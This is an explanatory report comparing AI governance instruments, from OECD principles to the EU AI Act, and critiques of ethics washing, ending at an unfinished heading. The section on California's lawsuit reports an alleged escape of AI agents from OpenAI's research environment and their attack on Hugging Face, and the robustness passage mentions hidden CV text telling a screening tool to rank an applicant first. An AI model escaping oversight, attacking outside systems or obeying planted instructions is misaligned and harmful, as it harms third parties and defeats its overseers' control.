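# AI governance frameworks, ethical guidelines and safety protocols: what they require and where they fall short

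## What kinds of rules govern AI, and how binding is each?

AI governance is the set of rules and institutions through which governments, companies and international organisations try to control how people build and use artificial intelligence. The body of written rules has grown quickly since the late 2010s and now ranges from one-page lists of values to the European Union's AI Act, a law of more than a hundred articles with fines that can reach tens of millions of euros or more. Lawyers call any such text an "instrument", whether or not a court would enforce it.

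Most of these instruments use the same words to describe what AI should be: fair, transparent, robust and accountable. They differ much more in whom they bind, who checks compliance, and what happens after a breach.

### Five kinds of instrument

AI instruments fall into five kinds: principles, voluntary commitments, company safety frameworks, technical standards, and laws, which include treaties.

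Principles are general statements of values, with no test for whether anyone has met them. The best-known set comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies, which adopted its AI Principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024. A government that adheres to them has a political but not a legal obligation to promote AI that respects human rights and democratic values.

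A voluntary commitment is a company's public promise to act in a certain way. The promise itself sets no legal penalty for breaking it. In July 2023 seven companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made eight promises to the White House about testing, securing and reporting on their models. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that nobody set up a way to monitor the promises, and that the wording gave no criteria for deciding whether a company had kept one.

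The newest commitments date from 29 September 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary package of internal controls, audits and board oversight. The package had no deadlines until December. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company has now agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

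Company safety frameworks are published policies describing how a developer will find and limit severe risks from its most capable models. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, was an early one. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have their own, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites others from Amazon, the South Korean firm NAVER and G42 of the United Arab Emirates. Most rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability (such as giving real help to someone making a biological weapon) at which the policy calls for stronger safeguards. Each company writes its own framework and can change it without anyone else's approval. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper on weaknesses in AI governance, calls that freedom a serious defect but acknowledges that these laboratories have invested more in safety infrastructure than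 any law required.

Technical standards are detailed specifications from standards bodies. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage its AI work, and a company can pay an outside certifier to confirm that it complies. Standards are normally voluntary, but European law gives companies an incentive to follow harmonised standards. Once the EU cites one in its Official Journal, anyone who follows it is presumed to comply with the matching part of the law. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines for these AI standards in April and August 2025. They published one, on quality management, in October 2026 and are still developing the rest.

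National and EU laws bind people whether or not they agreed to them. The AI Act, which the EU adopted in June 2024, bans some uses of AI, puts heavy duties on "high-risk" systems in sensitive areas such as recruitment, and has a separate chapter for general-purpose models. According to the law firm CMS, fines can reach the higher of €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for a banned practice, and the higher of €15 million or 3% for many other breaches.

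Much of that law does not yet apply. The original bans took effect in February 2025 and the duties on general-purpose models in August 2025, but the EU has postponed the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for the listed sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, introduced the postponement. It came into force in July 2026 and cites delays in preparing standards and setting up national authorities.

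Treaties are laws that states, or bodies such as the EU, agree to among themselves, and they bind only those that ratify them. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, calls its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence the first legally binding international treaty of its kind. It opened for signature in September 2024, but it needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe member states, before it binds anyone. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* page lists 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, but only one ratification, by the EU in May 2026. The EU is not a member state of the Council, so the treaty still needs all three member-state ratifications.

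### An applicant-ranking tool, and the words for those around it

Suppose a software firm sells a tool that reads job applications and ranks the applicants, and a supermarket chain uses it to decide whom to interview. Under the AI Act, the software firm is the provider, the organisation that develops an AI system or model and puts it on the market. The supermarket is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its work. The European Commission's *Article 3* page, which reproduces the Act's definitions, shows that these labels depend on what an organisation does. If the supermarket had commissioned the tool and run it under its own name, it would be both provider and deployer. The long list of definitions mentions the applicants only in passing, as "affected persons".

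The software firm probably didn't train the underlying AI but pays for access to a general-purpose model, such as a large language model, which can do many different tasks and which other firms can build into their products. In Europe, who supervises the tool depends on who built the model. If the same company, or two companies in the same group, made both the model and the tool, the Digital Omnibus generally gives supervision to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission. If the software firm used a model from a company outside its group, a national authority supervises the tool.

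A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. That standard changes as the technology advances, and drafters have handled this in different ways. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, counts a model as frontier if its developer used more than 10^26 computing operations to train it. The AI Act uses the term "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The White House promises of July 2023 covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, including GPT-4. Read literally, they would have required nothing of a company that always trailed the leader. Wang and colleagues note that when the second group of companies signed in September, the White House changed the point of comparison to the company's own most advanced model.

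Bias, transparency and robustness appear in nearly every instrument, but none of the 68 definitions in Article 3 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, covers them. Their ordinary meanings in the field are as follows.

Bias is a systematic difference in how a system treats groups of people, especially one that disadvantages a group protected by discrimination law. The ranking tool is biased if it places women below men with the same qualifications and experience.

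Transparency means giving users, deployers, regulators or the public information about a system and how its developers made it. The software firm is transparent when it tells the supermarket which past hiring decisions it used to train the tool.

Robustness is a system's ability to keep working as intended despite errors, unusual inputs or attacks. A robust CV-screening tool gives an applicant the same rank whether the CV is clean text or a poor scan, and it ignores hidden white text with an instruction to rank that applicant first.

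A tool can have one of these qualities without the others. Software that reliably marks women down, scan after scan, is robust and biased.

### Eleven instruments compared

| Instrument | Author and year | Whom it binds | Who checks | Penalty in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Principles | OECD, 2019, revised 2024 | Adhering governments, politically | OECD reports on progress | None |
| Recommendation on the Ethics of AI | UNESCO, 2021 | Member states, politically | States report on themselves | None |
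| White House voluntary commitments | Biden administration and companies, 2023 | 16 companies | No one | None |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | UK and South Korean governments and companies, 2024 | Companies that signed | Companies report on themselves | None |
| White House accord | Trump administration and companies, 2026 | Six companies | Internal team, hired auditor, board committee | None |
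| Responsible Scaling Policy | Anthropic, 2023, revised since | Anthropic | Anthropic and evaluators it invites | None |
| AI Risk Management Framework | US National Institute of Standards and Technology, 2023 | Organisations that choose it | No one | None |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | International standards bodies ISO and IEC, 2023 | Organisations that choose it | Certifiers, if the organisation wants a certificate | Loss of the certificate |
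| AI Act | EU, 2024, amended 2026 | Providers, deployers and others in the EU market | National authorities and the AI Office | Up to €35 million or 7% of turnover |
| SB 53 | California, 2025 | Developers of frontier models | State attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Framework Convention on AI | Council of Europe, 2024 | States and the EU, if they ratify, once it is in force | A conference of the parties that have ratified | No fines |

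Most of the instruments in this table do little to constrain the ranking tool. The OECD's principles call for fairness but include no test for it. The White House promises don't apply to a software firm that never signed them, and company safety frameworks deal with catastrophes, not with who gets an interview. An ISO certificate would cover the firm's management procedures but not the rankings themselves. The AI Act lists recruitment among its high-risk uses, but those duties start in December 2027. Until then, the supermarket's main legal worry is ordinary discrimination law.

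### How one kind turns into another

Principles supply vocabulary, companies turn it into policies, and legislators make some of those policies compulsory. Company safety frameworks have gone through all three stages. The OECD's 2019 principles asked for AI that is robust, secure and safe. Anthropic wrote its own version of safety into a policy in 2023. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, a group of companies promised governments that each would publish a similar framework, and in 2025 California's SB 53 required large frontier developers to publish and follow one. Wildeford defends this order of events in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, arguing that a practice that has worked voluntarily gives legislators evidence that a rule will be workable, much as early airlines' own safety practices later became the basis of US aviation regulation. The 2026 accord may also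 become compulsory, since Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to make it binding.

Governments can also withdraw binding rules. President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, which ended its mandatory requirements. The promises that companies had made to the Biden White House formally stayed in place because no one had a reason to cancel them. The companies had said they would keep these promises until regulation on the same issues came into force, and no such federal regulation is in force yet.

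### Between voluntary and binding

"Voluntary" and "binding" are the ends of a scale. The Council of Europe's AI treaty is designed to be binding but currently obliges no one. A promise described as voluntary can also lead to a court case.

In the United States, voluntary promises are usually enforced through consumer law. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids deceptive business practices, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can treat a broken public promise as deception. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) warned that a company that broke its 2023 White House commitments could face an FTC case. Kelley Drye's *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just Voluntary* reached the same view but conceded that verbs such as "developing" and "prioritizing" gave the companies leeway.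 The FTC already enforces privacy promises this way. MediaPost's *FTC Warns AI Companies To Keep Privacy Promises* cites its cases against the health companies GoodRx and BetterHelp, which had allegedly disclosed customers' data for advertising after promising confidentiality. In the same warning, the FTC told AI companies that their commitments to customers count "regardless of how or where the commitment was made".

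Neely (2026) reports in *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)*, citing the Associated Press, that eight state attorneys general had sued OpenAI by October 2026 for allegedly misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety, particularly for children. In November, California sued OpenAI over different assurances. In the state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. He also alleges that in July 2026 hundreds of AI agents running on such models got out of the company's research environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. California is seeking civil penalties under its unfair competition law. No court has yet ruled on whether such safety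 statements can support a claim of this kind.

Securities law, which forbids misleading investors, works similarly. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission settled with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, which paid a combined $400,000 over false claims about their use of AI. Those claims were about what the firms' technology could do. A case over a safety promise would be harder, because prosecutors would have to show that investors relied on the promise or would have cared about it.

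 In a case that the commission itself brings, the test is whether a reasonable investor would have thought the statement important.

All these routes depend on comparing a company's conduct with its own statements. There is little basis for a deception case against a developer that promises nothing, and developers that have already promised a great deal now have a legal reason to make their future commitments vaguer.

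## What do the international principles ask for?

By early 2019, companies, governments and campaign groups had published at least 84 sets of ethical principles or guidelines for AI, nearly nine in ten of them after 2016. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) counted how many of them mentioned each value. No value appeared in all 84. Transparency appeared in 73, justice and fairness in 68, avoiding harm and responsibility in 60 each, privacy in 47, and solidarity in only six.

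The documents had less in common than these counts suggest. On transparency, some called for organisations to disclose source code, while others called for them to disclose how they used data, what the system's limitations were, or simply that they were using AI. Data protection authorities and non-profits were the main groups proposing audits as a remedy, while companies proposed most of the technical solutions. The justice and fairness category covered ideas as different as the absence of bias, diversity, rights of appeal and access to AI's benefits. The writers were also a narrow group. Organisations in the United States and the United Kingdom produced 34 of the 84 documents, and no African or South American country had one of its own.

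### The OECD principles

In May 2019 the OECD's then 36 members and six other countries, including Argentina and Brazil, adopted the OECD's AI principles, as AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reported. A month later the leaders of the G20, which includes China and Russia, welcomed a set of AI principles drawn from them. The OECD now counts 47 adherents to its principles.

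The text itself, the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), carries only an expectation that adherents "will do their best" to implement it. Its first half sets out five principles for "AI actors", meaning anyone who plays an active part in building or running an AI system:

1. Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being: AI should benefit people and the planet and reduce inequalities, including those between men and women.
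2. Human rights and democratic values: AI actors should obey the law and respect people's rights, with fairness and privacy among them.
3. Transparency and explainability.
4. Robustness, security and safety.
5. Accountability: AI actors should answer for how their systems work, keep records that let others trace a decision, and manage risks throughout a system's life.

The second half makes five recommendations to governments. They should invest in AI research and open datasets, and support shared infrastructure such as data and computing power. They should also create a policy environment that allows experiments, prepare workers for changes in the labour market, and cooperate internationally, including on technical standards. None of the five calls for a regulator or penalties. On regulation, governments should review their rules "as appropriate" to encourage innovation and competition for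 trustworthy AI. JD Supra's *AI Watch*, a guide to AI regulation, notes that the recommendation contains no explicit provision for overseeing compliance. Whether a company has to follow the principles depends on what its own government does with them.

Even if the firm that sells the applicant-ranking tool wants to follow the principles, it will find little help on fairness. The second principle lists fairness with equality, diversity and social justice and defines none of them. "Harmful bias" appears later, as one of the risks that AI actors should manage. The firm could aim to put the same share of male and female applicants on the interview list, or to give equally experienced men and women the same chance of an interview. If male and female applicants differ in experience, the tool generally can't do both, and the text gives no reason to prefer either.

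The transparency principle is more specific. It asks for information that does four things:

- gives people a general understanding of the system, including its limitations
- makes them aware that they are dealing with AI, including at work
- explains, in plain language, the data, factors or logic behind an output
- lets anyone whom the output harms challenge it

A rejected applicant would benefit most from the last two. But the explanation is required only "where feasible and useful", and the text lets whoever holds the information judge when that is. It also doesn't name a body to hear the applicant's challenge.

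The OECD's robustness principle calls for systems that "function appropriately" and pose no "unreasonable" risk in normal use, foreseeable misuse or other adverse conditions. This covers the badly scanned CV and the hidden white text, but the principle sets no maximum error rate for the tool and specifies no test for the firm to run.

The OECD revised its AI Principles in May 2024, partly because of generative AI. The new version calls for ways to override, repair or shut down a system that risks causing undue harm. It also covers misuse and uses the developer never intended, and it adds misinformation and environmental sustainability. AI actors should now work with their suppliers and users to manage risks, which matters to a firm that builds its product on someone else's model. The revision does not define fairness or provide a measure of robustness.

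Some of this looseness is deliberate. The OECD wanted a text flexible enough to outlast particular technologies, and 47 adherents with different discrimination laws would have struggled to agree on a single numerical test. In a 2024 review, the OECD concluded that adherents were implementing the recommendation and that it remained "fully relevant", though the committee that produced the review had also proposed the principles.

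### UNESCO's longer list

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. All 193 member states at the time backed it, including China. The United States had left the agency and did not rejoin until 2023. The recommendation is much longer than the OECD's and more specific in places. It states that no one should use AI systems for social scoring or mass surveillance, and has separate chapters on subjects including gender, culture and the environment. It also calls on governments to introduce ethical impact assessments, in which an organisation works out whom a system might harm before using it.

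UNESCO adds little for the ranking tool. It asks AI actors to make reasonable efforts to avoid discriminatory outcomes but, like the OECD, doesn't say how to measure those outcomes.

### What companies disclosed under the Hiroshima Process

In 2023, the G7 group of large democracies took a different approach by addressing developers directly. Its Hiroshima AI Process produced a set of guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI systems. The code lists 11 actions, including finding and reducing risks, reporting publicly, and helping people recognise AI-generated content. It covers fairness in less detail than the OECD or UNESCO texts. *The Gender Code* (2025), a study of how AI governance treats gender, found that neither Hiroshima document explicitly mentions gender, although developers could apply the general duties on risk to gender-related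 harms.

The Hiroshima code stands out because companies publish reports on how they follow it. In February 2025 the OECD launched a reporting framework with 39 questions, and it publishes the answers. No one checks them. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, organisations themselves attest that their answers are accurate to the best of their knowledge. The OECD also stresses that listing a company does not endorse or certify it, according to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*.

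Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI submitted reports in the first round, as did telecoms operators, consultancies and research bodies (OECD, 2025). The OECD studied 20 of these reports and was fairly positive about them. Its summary, *G7 AI transparency reporting*, describes companies testing their systems with simulated attacks and, among developers of the most capable models, setting capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. Tools for marking AI-generated content, such as watermarks, were still in limited use. Several participants said writing the report had helped their technical, legal and executive teams work together.

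An outside review was more critical of the same material. For *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) read the 24 reports that organisations had submitted by late November 2025, surveyed 110 people in the field and interviewed some of those involved. The reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages, with nine from Japan and seven from the United States. Thirteen described company-wide practices, ten combined these with details of particular models, and one focused on specific models, so a customer might not be able to compare two suppliers' reports.

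Most of the answers were too general to verify. Companies described red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, but rarely gave error rates or test scores that would show whether it had worked. Most didn't separate what they were already doing from what they planned to do. Some leading model developers linked to their own published policies, though they had plenty of staff to write a detailed answer. Bogen and colleagues partly blame the questions, many of which asked whether an organisation did something rather than how, so a company asked whether it protects privacy could truthfully answer that it has a privacy policy.

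Ranking the reports would put pressure on companies to write better ones, but participants strongly opposed it. They told the OECD that a ranking could penalise companies for being honest and drive them away. The worry is reasonable because the scheme is voluntary, and a company that admits a weakness looks worse than one that stays silent. Bogen and colleagues add that companies may resist closer comparison because it would expose gaps in their practices. Even among the 17 organisations on the task force that helped to develop the framework, fewer than half submitted a report.

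The OECD released a second version in May 2026. It gives model developers, application developers and deployers separate questions, so the firm selling the ranking tool and the supermarket using it could each report on the parts they control. By the launch, more than 50 organisations had pledged to report (OECD, 2026). They include Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, as well as many small firms, the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school. Anthropic and Google, which both reported in the first round, were not on the list, though they can still submit a report at any time. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, judges the second version an improvement but warns that a company could describe its process for managing risk without naming any risk it faces.

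### A treaty that leaves states a choice

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention, adopted in May 2024, covers much of the same ground as the principles. According to its explanatory report, it has articles on transparency and oversight, equality and non-discrimination, and reliability. Unlike the principles, it creates legal obligations for the states that ratify it.

How far those obligations reach depends on who uses the AI. Marcu (2024) explains in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* that each party must apply the treaty's principles to public authorities and to private companies acting on their behalf. A city council that used the ranking tool to hire staff would be covered in any state that had joined. For other private companies, each party must address the risks, but it can do so either by applying the treaty's principles to them directly or by taking "other appropriate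 measures".

Three parties or prospective parties have made declarations about how they will apply the treaty to private actors, and the Dutch Treaty Database reproduces them. Norway declared when it signed that it would apply the treaty's principles to private actors. The EU will do so through the AI Act, so the treaty would add little to the duties that a supermarket in France already has under EU law. Ukraine chose other appropriate measures but didn't specify them. A supermarket chain operating in all three could therefore face different rules in each.

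Mondaq's *Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law* reports that the Council of Europe's own Commissioner for Human Rights criticised the draft treaty because it did not require laws that protect people against violations by companies as well as by states. The commissioner also wanted an explicit right to human review of automated decisions. The final treaty does require states to provide remedies for human rights violations.

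The treaty is still not in force. Armenia, North Macedonia and Albania signed it in the first half of 2026, but it needs four more ratifications, followed by a Council of Europe waiting period of at least three months. Even if all four ratifications came before the end of December 2026, the treaty would not enter into force until 1 April 2027.

### How the OECD's definition became law

The OECD's definition of an AI system has had a clear effect on legislation, although critics often argue that principles change nothing. How a law defines an AI system determines what it covers.

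The OECD defines AI by what a system does. Its current definition describes an AI system as a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", such as forecasts or text. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, instead defined AI with a list of techniques that included machine learning and statistical methods. Such a list can go out of date, and this one risked covering ordinary statistical software.

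The OECD settled on that wording in November 2023, a month before EU negotiators reached their deal on the Act. The 2019 version referred to "human-defined objectives". The new one allows for implicit objectives, which suits models that learn their objectives from training data, and it adds "content" to the list of outputs so that it clearly covers generative AI. The final Act copied the core of this definition almost word for word. The main change was that the Act includes autonomy and adaptiveness in the definition itself, while the OECD mentions them in a separate sentence.

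Under this definition, the applicant-ranking tool is an AI system because it infers a ranking from the CVs. A spreadsheet that sorts applicants by years of experience falls outside the Act because it infers nothing and only applies a rule that someone in the personnel department wrote.

The Council of Europe treaty copies the OECD definition even more closely. In the version the Council of the EU published, the only substantive change is that outputs "may" rather than "can" influence their environment. California's SB 53 uses similar language for AI models. Drafters could borrow the definition easily because, unlike the principles on fairness or transparency, it places no duty on anyone. But laws that borrow it don't change automatically when the OECD revises it. The US National AI Initiative Act, which Congress passed before the revision, still defines AI by its "human-defined objectives".

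## Are ethical principles enough on their own?

Principles such as fairness and transparency are meant to change how people build and use AI. Critics have long argued that a list of values can't do that by itself, and a few experiments have tested whether ethical guidance changes what developers do.

### What doctors have and AI developers lack

Many AI principles closely resemble the four classic principles of medical ethics: respect for autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) argued that these work in medicine because doctors also have a shared duty to the patient, a long professional history, proven methods for turning principles into practice, and strong accountability. AI development lacked all four of these conditions. As of December 2026, the gaps in methods and accountability have narrowed, but those in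 duty and professional history are almost as wide as they were.

Doctors and patients broadly want the same thing, and doctors have a fiduciary duty to put the patient's interests first. AI developers owe their main duty to their employer and its shareholders. The supermarket pays for the applicant-ranking tool and wants a shortlist quickly, while the applicants want someone to consider them properly. The AI Act will impose requirements on both the software firm and the supermarket, but neither will have to put an applicant's interests ahead of its own.

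Medicine has also had a long time to learn from its failures. The American Medical Association published its first code in 1847. Nazi experiments on prisoners led to the Nuremberg Code of 1947, and the Tuskegee study, in which US researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated, led to the Belmont Report of 1978. AI developers come from many fields and have no common code of this kind. Computing's professional bodies can expel a member for misconduct, but that person can usually carry on working because few countries require a licence.

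Mittelstadt suggested licensing developers of high-risk systems, perhaps starting with facial recognition for the police. The AI Act and California's SB 53 regulate companies instead. That partly fits another of Mittelstadt's recommendations, to stop blaming individual engineers for ethical failures when their employers decide what they build.

Hospitals have ethics committees and past cases to help them apply a principle to a particular patient. A software firm has to turn "be fair" into a rule for recruitment, and then into a requirement for one tool, making a new judgement at each step. *Ethics of AI* (2021), a review of 27 studies, found that the obstacles researchers reported most often were vague principles and a lack of ethical knowledge. Frameworks and standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 now give companies more help, but mostly with organising their work, and companies still have to decide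 which outcomes are fair.

Accountability has changed most. In 2019 a patient could sue a negligent doctor, and a medical board could take away the doctor's licence, but people harmed by AI had few similar ways to hold anyone responsible outside areas such as privacy law. Companies can now face fines under the AI Act and SB 53, and US states are suing OpenAI under consumer law. Rejected job applicants have gained less, because the AI Act's recruitment rules don't apply yet.

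### Two "fair" and "transparent" ranking tools

Mittelstadt's deeper objection is that agreement on a word can hide disagreement about what to do. Philosophers call ideas such as fairness "essentially contested concepts" because reasonable people with different moral and political views interpret them differently.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to the supermarket for management jobs, and it has time for 60 interviews. Forty of the men and 20 of the women have at least five years' experience.

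One version of the ranking tool never receives an applicant's name or gender and ranks everyone by experience. It selects the 40 experienced men and the 20 experienced women. The software firm can call this fair because two people with the same experience get the same rank. The firm publishes the complete scoring formula to be transparent.

Another version records gender and selects the 30 highest-ranked men and the 30 highest-ranked women. Ten women with less than five years' experience get an interview, and ten men with more do not. The firm can call this fair too, because men and women now have an equal chance, and the difference in experience may exist because earlier managers preferred to promote men. To be transparent, the firm sends each rejected applicant a plain explanation of the main factors, but it keeps the formula secret so that applicants can't tailor their CVs to it.

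The firm can't build both versions into one tool, because it has to either use gender or ignore it, and either publish the formula or keep it secret. Either version fits a promise to be "fair and transparent", but the applicants who lose out under it could say that the firm had broken that promise. Discrimination law in a particular country might rule out one version, but then the choice would be settled by the law rather than the principle. More precise wording wouldn't remove the choice either, since some mathematical measures of fairness conflict.

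A compromise on data is possible. Rozado (2026), in a report for the Manhattan Institute, a US think tank, studied how large language models choose between job candidates. The report recommends hiding demographic details from the model while still monitoring results for each group. The supermarket could do this by giving gender data only to an auditor. The auditor would find that 40 men and 20 women had reached the interview stage, and the supermarket would still have to decide whether to act.

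### Missing enforcement and the charge of ethics washing

Vague principles would matter less if an authority defined their terms and punished breaches. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2019) compares 21 major guidelines, asks whether such documents affect decisions in AI development, and answers "No, most often not". A company that ignores its own guidelines risks bad publicity, and an individual might lose membership of a professional body. Those penalties are weak compared with the daily pressures of speed and profit on engineers who have neither training in ethics nor the power to raise concerns.

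Privacy, accountability and fairness each appeared in 17 of the 21 guidelines, and Hagendorff noted that these are the topics engineers can most easily address with technical fixes. Only two guidelines covered protecting whistleblowers, the people most likely to know when a company has broken its commitments.

Hagendorff's case was mainly theoretical, and it included a counterexample. In 2018 Google withdrew from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, after its employees protested. Hagendorff suggested that Google may have feared for its reputation. If so, the withdrawal was still real, but this kind of restraint is unreliable because, as Mittelstadt pointed out, the fear of bad publicity works only while the public is paying attention.

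Munn (2022), in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, argued that principles are meaningless, isolated and toothless. Munn called them isolated because the AI industry and computer science degrees largely ignore ethics. One of Munn's examples is the outside council that Google set up in 2019 to review its work against its AI principles. The council could not veto projects, and Google dissolved it within days, after criticism of its membership. Munn also cites interviews at five companies developing AI. Everyone interviewed agreed that ethics was important, but said their development practices did not take it into account. Five companies are too few to represent an industry, but the interviews still suggest that developers can value ethics without considering it in their work.

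Munn's most serious claim is that principles do harm by using up money and staff that could go to better approaches, such as auditing. This assumes that work on principles comes at the expense of those approaches, and there is some evidence against that. Jobin and colleagues found in 2019 that data protection authorities and non-profits used their own ethics guidelines to call for audits. Munn's point applies better to a company that writes principles and does nothing else.

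Critics call that behaviour "ethics washing". In the journal issue *Technology Ethics in Action* (2021), Green defines the term as using the language of ethics to defuse criticism and resist regulation without committing to ethical behaviour. Hagendorff and Munn both accuse companies of this, arguing that their guidelines encourage legislators to think the industry can govern itself.

Green cites a study of 36 prominent AI principles documents, in which the number published each year rose from two in 2014 to 16 in 2018. Over the same period, technology companies faced a series of scandals, including Cambridge Analytica's harvesting of data from millions of Facebook users. The timing fits an insincere response to the scandals, but companies that sincerely wanted to do better would have published principles at the same time.

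Motives are difficult to prove, so it is more useful to ask whether principles have kept binding law away. They did not in Europe, where the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, soon after the rush of guidelines. The United States is a stronger example, because no federal law has yet replaced the promises companies made to the White House in 2023. But Congress has had many other reasons not to pass one, and nobody has shown that the promises were the cause.

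Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, accepts that ethics washing is on the rise but warns against the opposite mistake. "Ethics bashing" means treating ethics as nothing more than company codes and advisory boards, and dismissing the whole subject because companies misuse them. But anyone who says ethics washing is wrong is already making a moral argument. For Bietti, ethics is a way of inquiring into what people should do, and it can help them judge rival policies, including whether a company should regulate itself at all.

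This is a good defence of moral philosophy, but it does little to support published lists of principles. Munn used "ethics" narrowly to mean a set of moral principles, so Munn could be right about the lists and Bietti about moral philosophy. Ratti (2025) similarly argues in *Three Kinds of AI Ethics* that some critics judge one kind of AI ethics by the goals of another. A philosopher could help the supermarket think through its choice between the two ranking tools, even though a one-page list could not.

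Harcourt (2026), in *Ethics-washing and Us-washing*, argues that criticising AI can let people avoid responsibility for the values that AI systems embody. If the supermarket's managers favoured men for years and the software firm trained its tool on their decisions, the managers share the blame for the tool's rankings.

### Does reading a code change what developers do?

The best-known experiment on this question tested the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional body. The code is for computing professionals in general and is not a set of AI principles. For *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States with at least five years' experience.

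The participants imagined that they had just joined a company as its lead developer. About half read that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. The others read that it was based on the ACM code, saw a short version of the code and could open the full text. Everyone then read 11 short scenarios and, for each, chose between two actions or said they were unsure. The scenarios covered subjects such as collecting users' data, reporting problems and being honest with customers. One resembled Volkswagen's "Dieselgate" scandal, in which software cut a car's emissions only when it detected an official test.

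The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the two groups on any scenario, among either students or professionals. In the Dieselgate scenario, 21 of the 49 professionals who saw the code of ethics and 21 of the 56 who didn't were willing to write software that would cheat the test.

Critics of principles, including Hagendorff and Munn, often cite this result, but it has limits:

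- The comparison group had also read about strong ethical standards. The experiment therefore measured what the code adds to a general appeal to ethics, and not what happens when a company never mentions ethics.
- The groups were small. In the scenario about user data, 59% of the professionals who saw the code chose one particular option, compared with 46% of those who didn't, and the students' answers differed in the same direction. An experiment of this size can't distinguish a gap like that from chance.
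- The participants reported what they would do. Developers with a real manager and a real deadline might behave differently.
- Nobody enforced the code. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis of research on professional behaviour, which found that codes reduce unethical conduct only when organisations build them into their culture and actively enforce them.

More encouragingly, none of the 19 students who recognised the Dieselgate story would write the cheating software, while the other students were significantly more willing to do so. McNamara and colleagues suggest that examples from the news may influence developers more than a code does. But the researchers didn't randomly assign who knew the story, and students who follow the news may differ from their classmates in other ways.

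In a later and larger experiment, *Codes of ethics in IT* (Kluge Corrêa, William Santos and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 225 IT students and professionals to see or not see a multimedia version of the ACM's 2018 code. Again, the two groups' answers to ethical dilemmas did not differ significantly. The researchers described their method as passive and recommended testing more active ways of teaching a code. Given these two results, simply showing developers a code is unlikely to have a large effect on how they answer a questionnaire. Neither experiment tested a code backed by training, managers and penalties.

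*Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026), a paper on how computer science students look for jobs, notes that most studies of ethics teaching measure students' self-reported interest in ethics. Only a few have observed people applying what they learned.

Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, did examine real work, on a task close to the applicant-ranking tool. About 400 machine learning engineers, most of them in a university training programme, each built an algorithm to predict people's maths scores from details on a job application. The researchers then ran the algorithms on 20,000 people whose real scores they knew. They had randomly divided the engineers into four main groups:

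- One group received training data from an unrepresentative sample of people.
- Another received representative data.
- A third received the unrepresentative data and a reminder that algorithms can be biased.
- A fourth received the unrepresentative data, the reminder and a plain guide to correcting for such samples.

Better data reduced bias the most. About a third of its benefit came from engineers putting in more effort when they had good data. The reminder made predictions more accurate, but mainly by making them less erratic rather than less biased. The guide helped engineers who understood it reduce bias, but most engineers didn't follow its advice, and their algorithms were worse than those of engineers who had received only the reminder.

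A principle such as "be fair" works much like the reminder. If these results carry over to commercial hiring software, a rule about training data would help the supermarket's applicants more than an instruction to its programmers would. Cowgill and colleagues caution that many of their findings may be specific to their setting, which for most participants was a graded homework assignment.

### What principles have achieved

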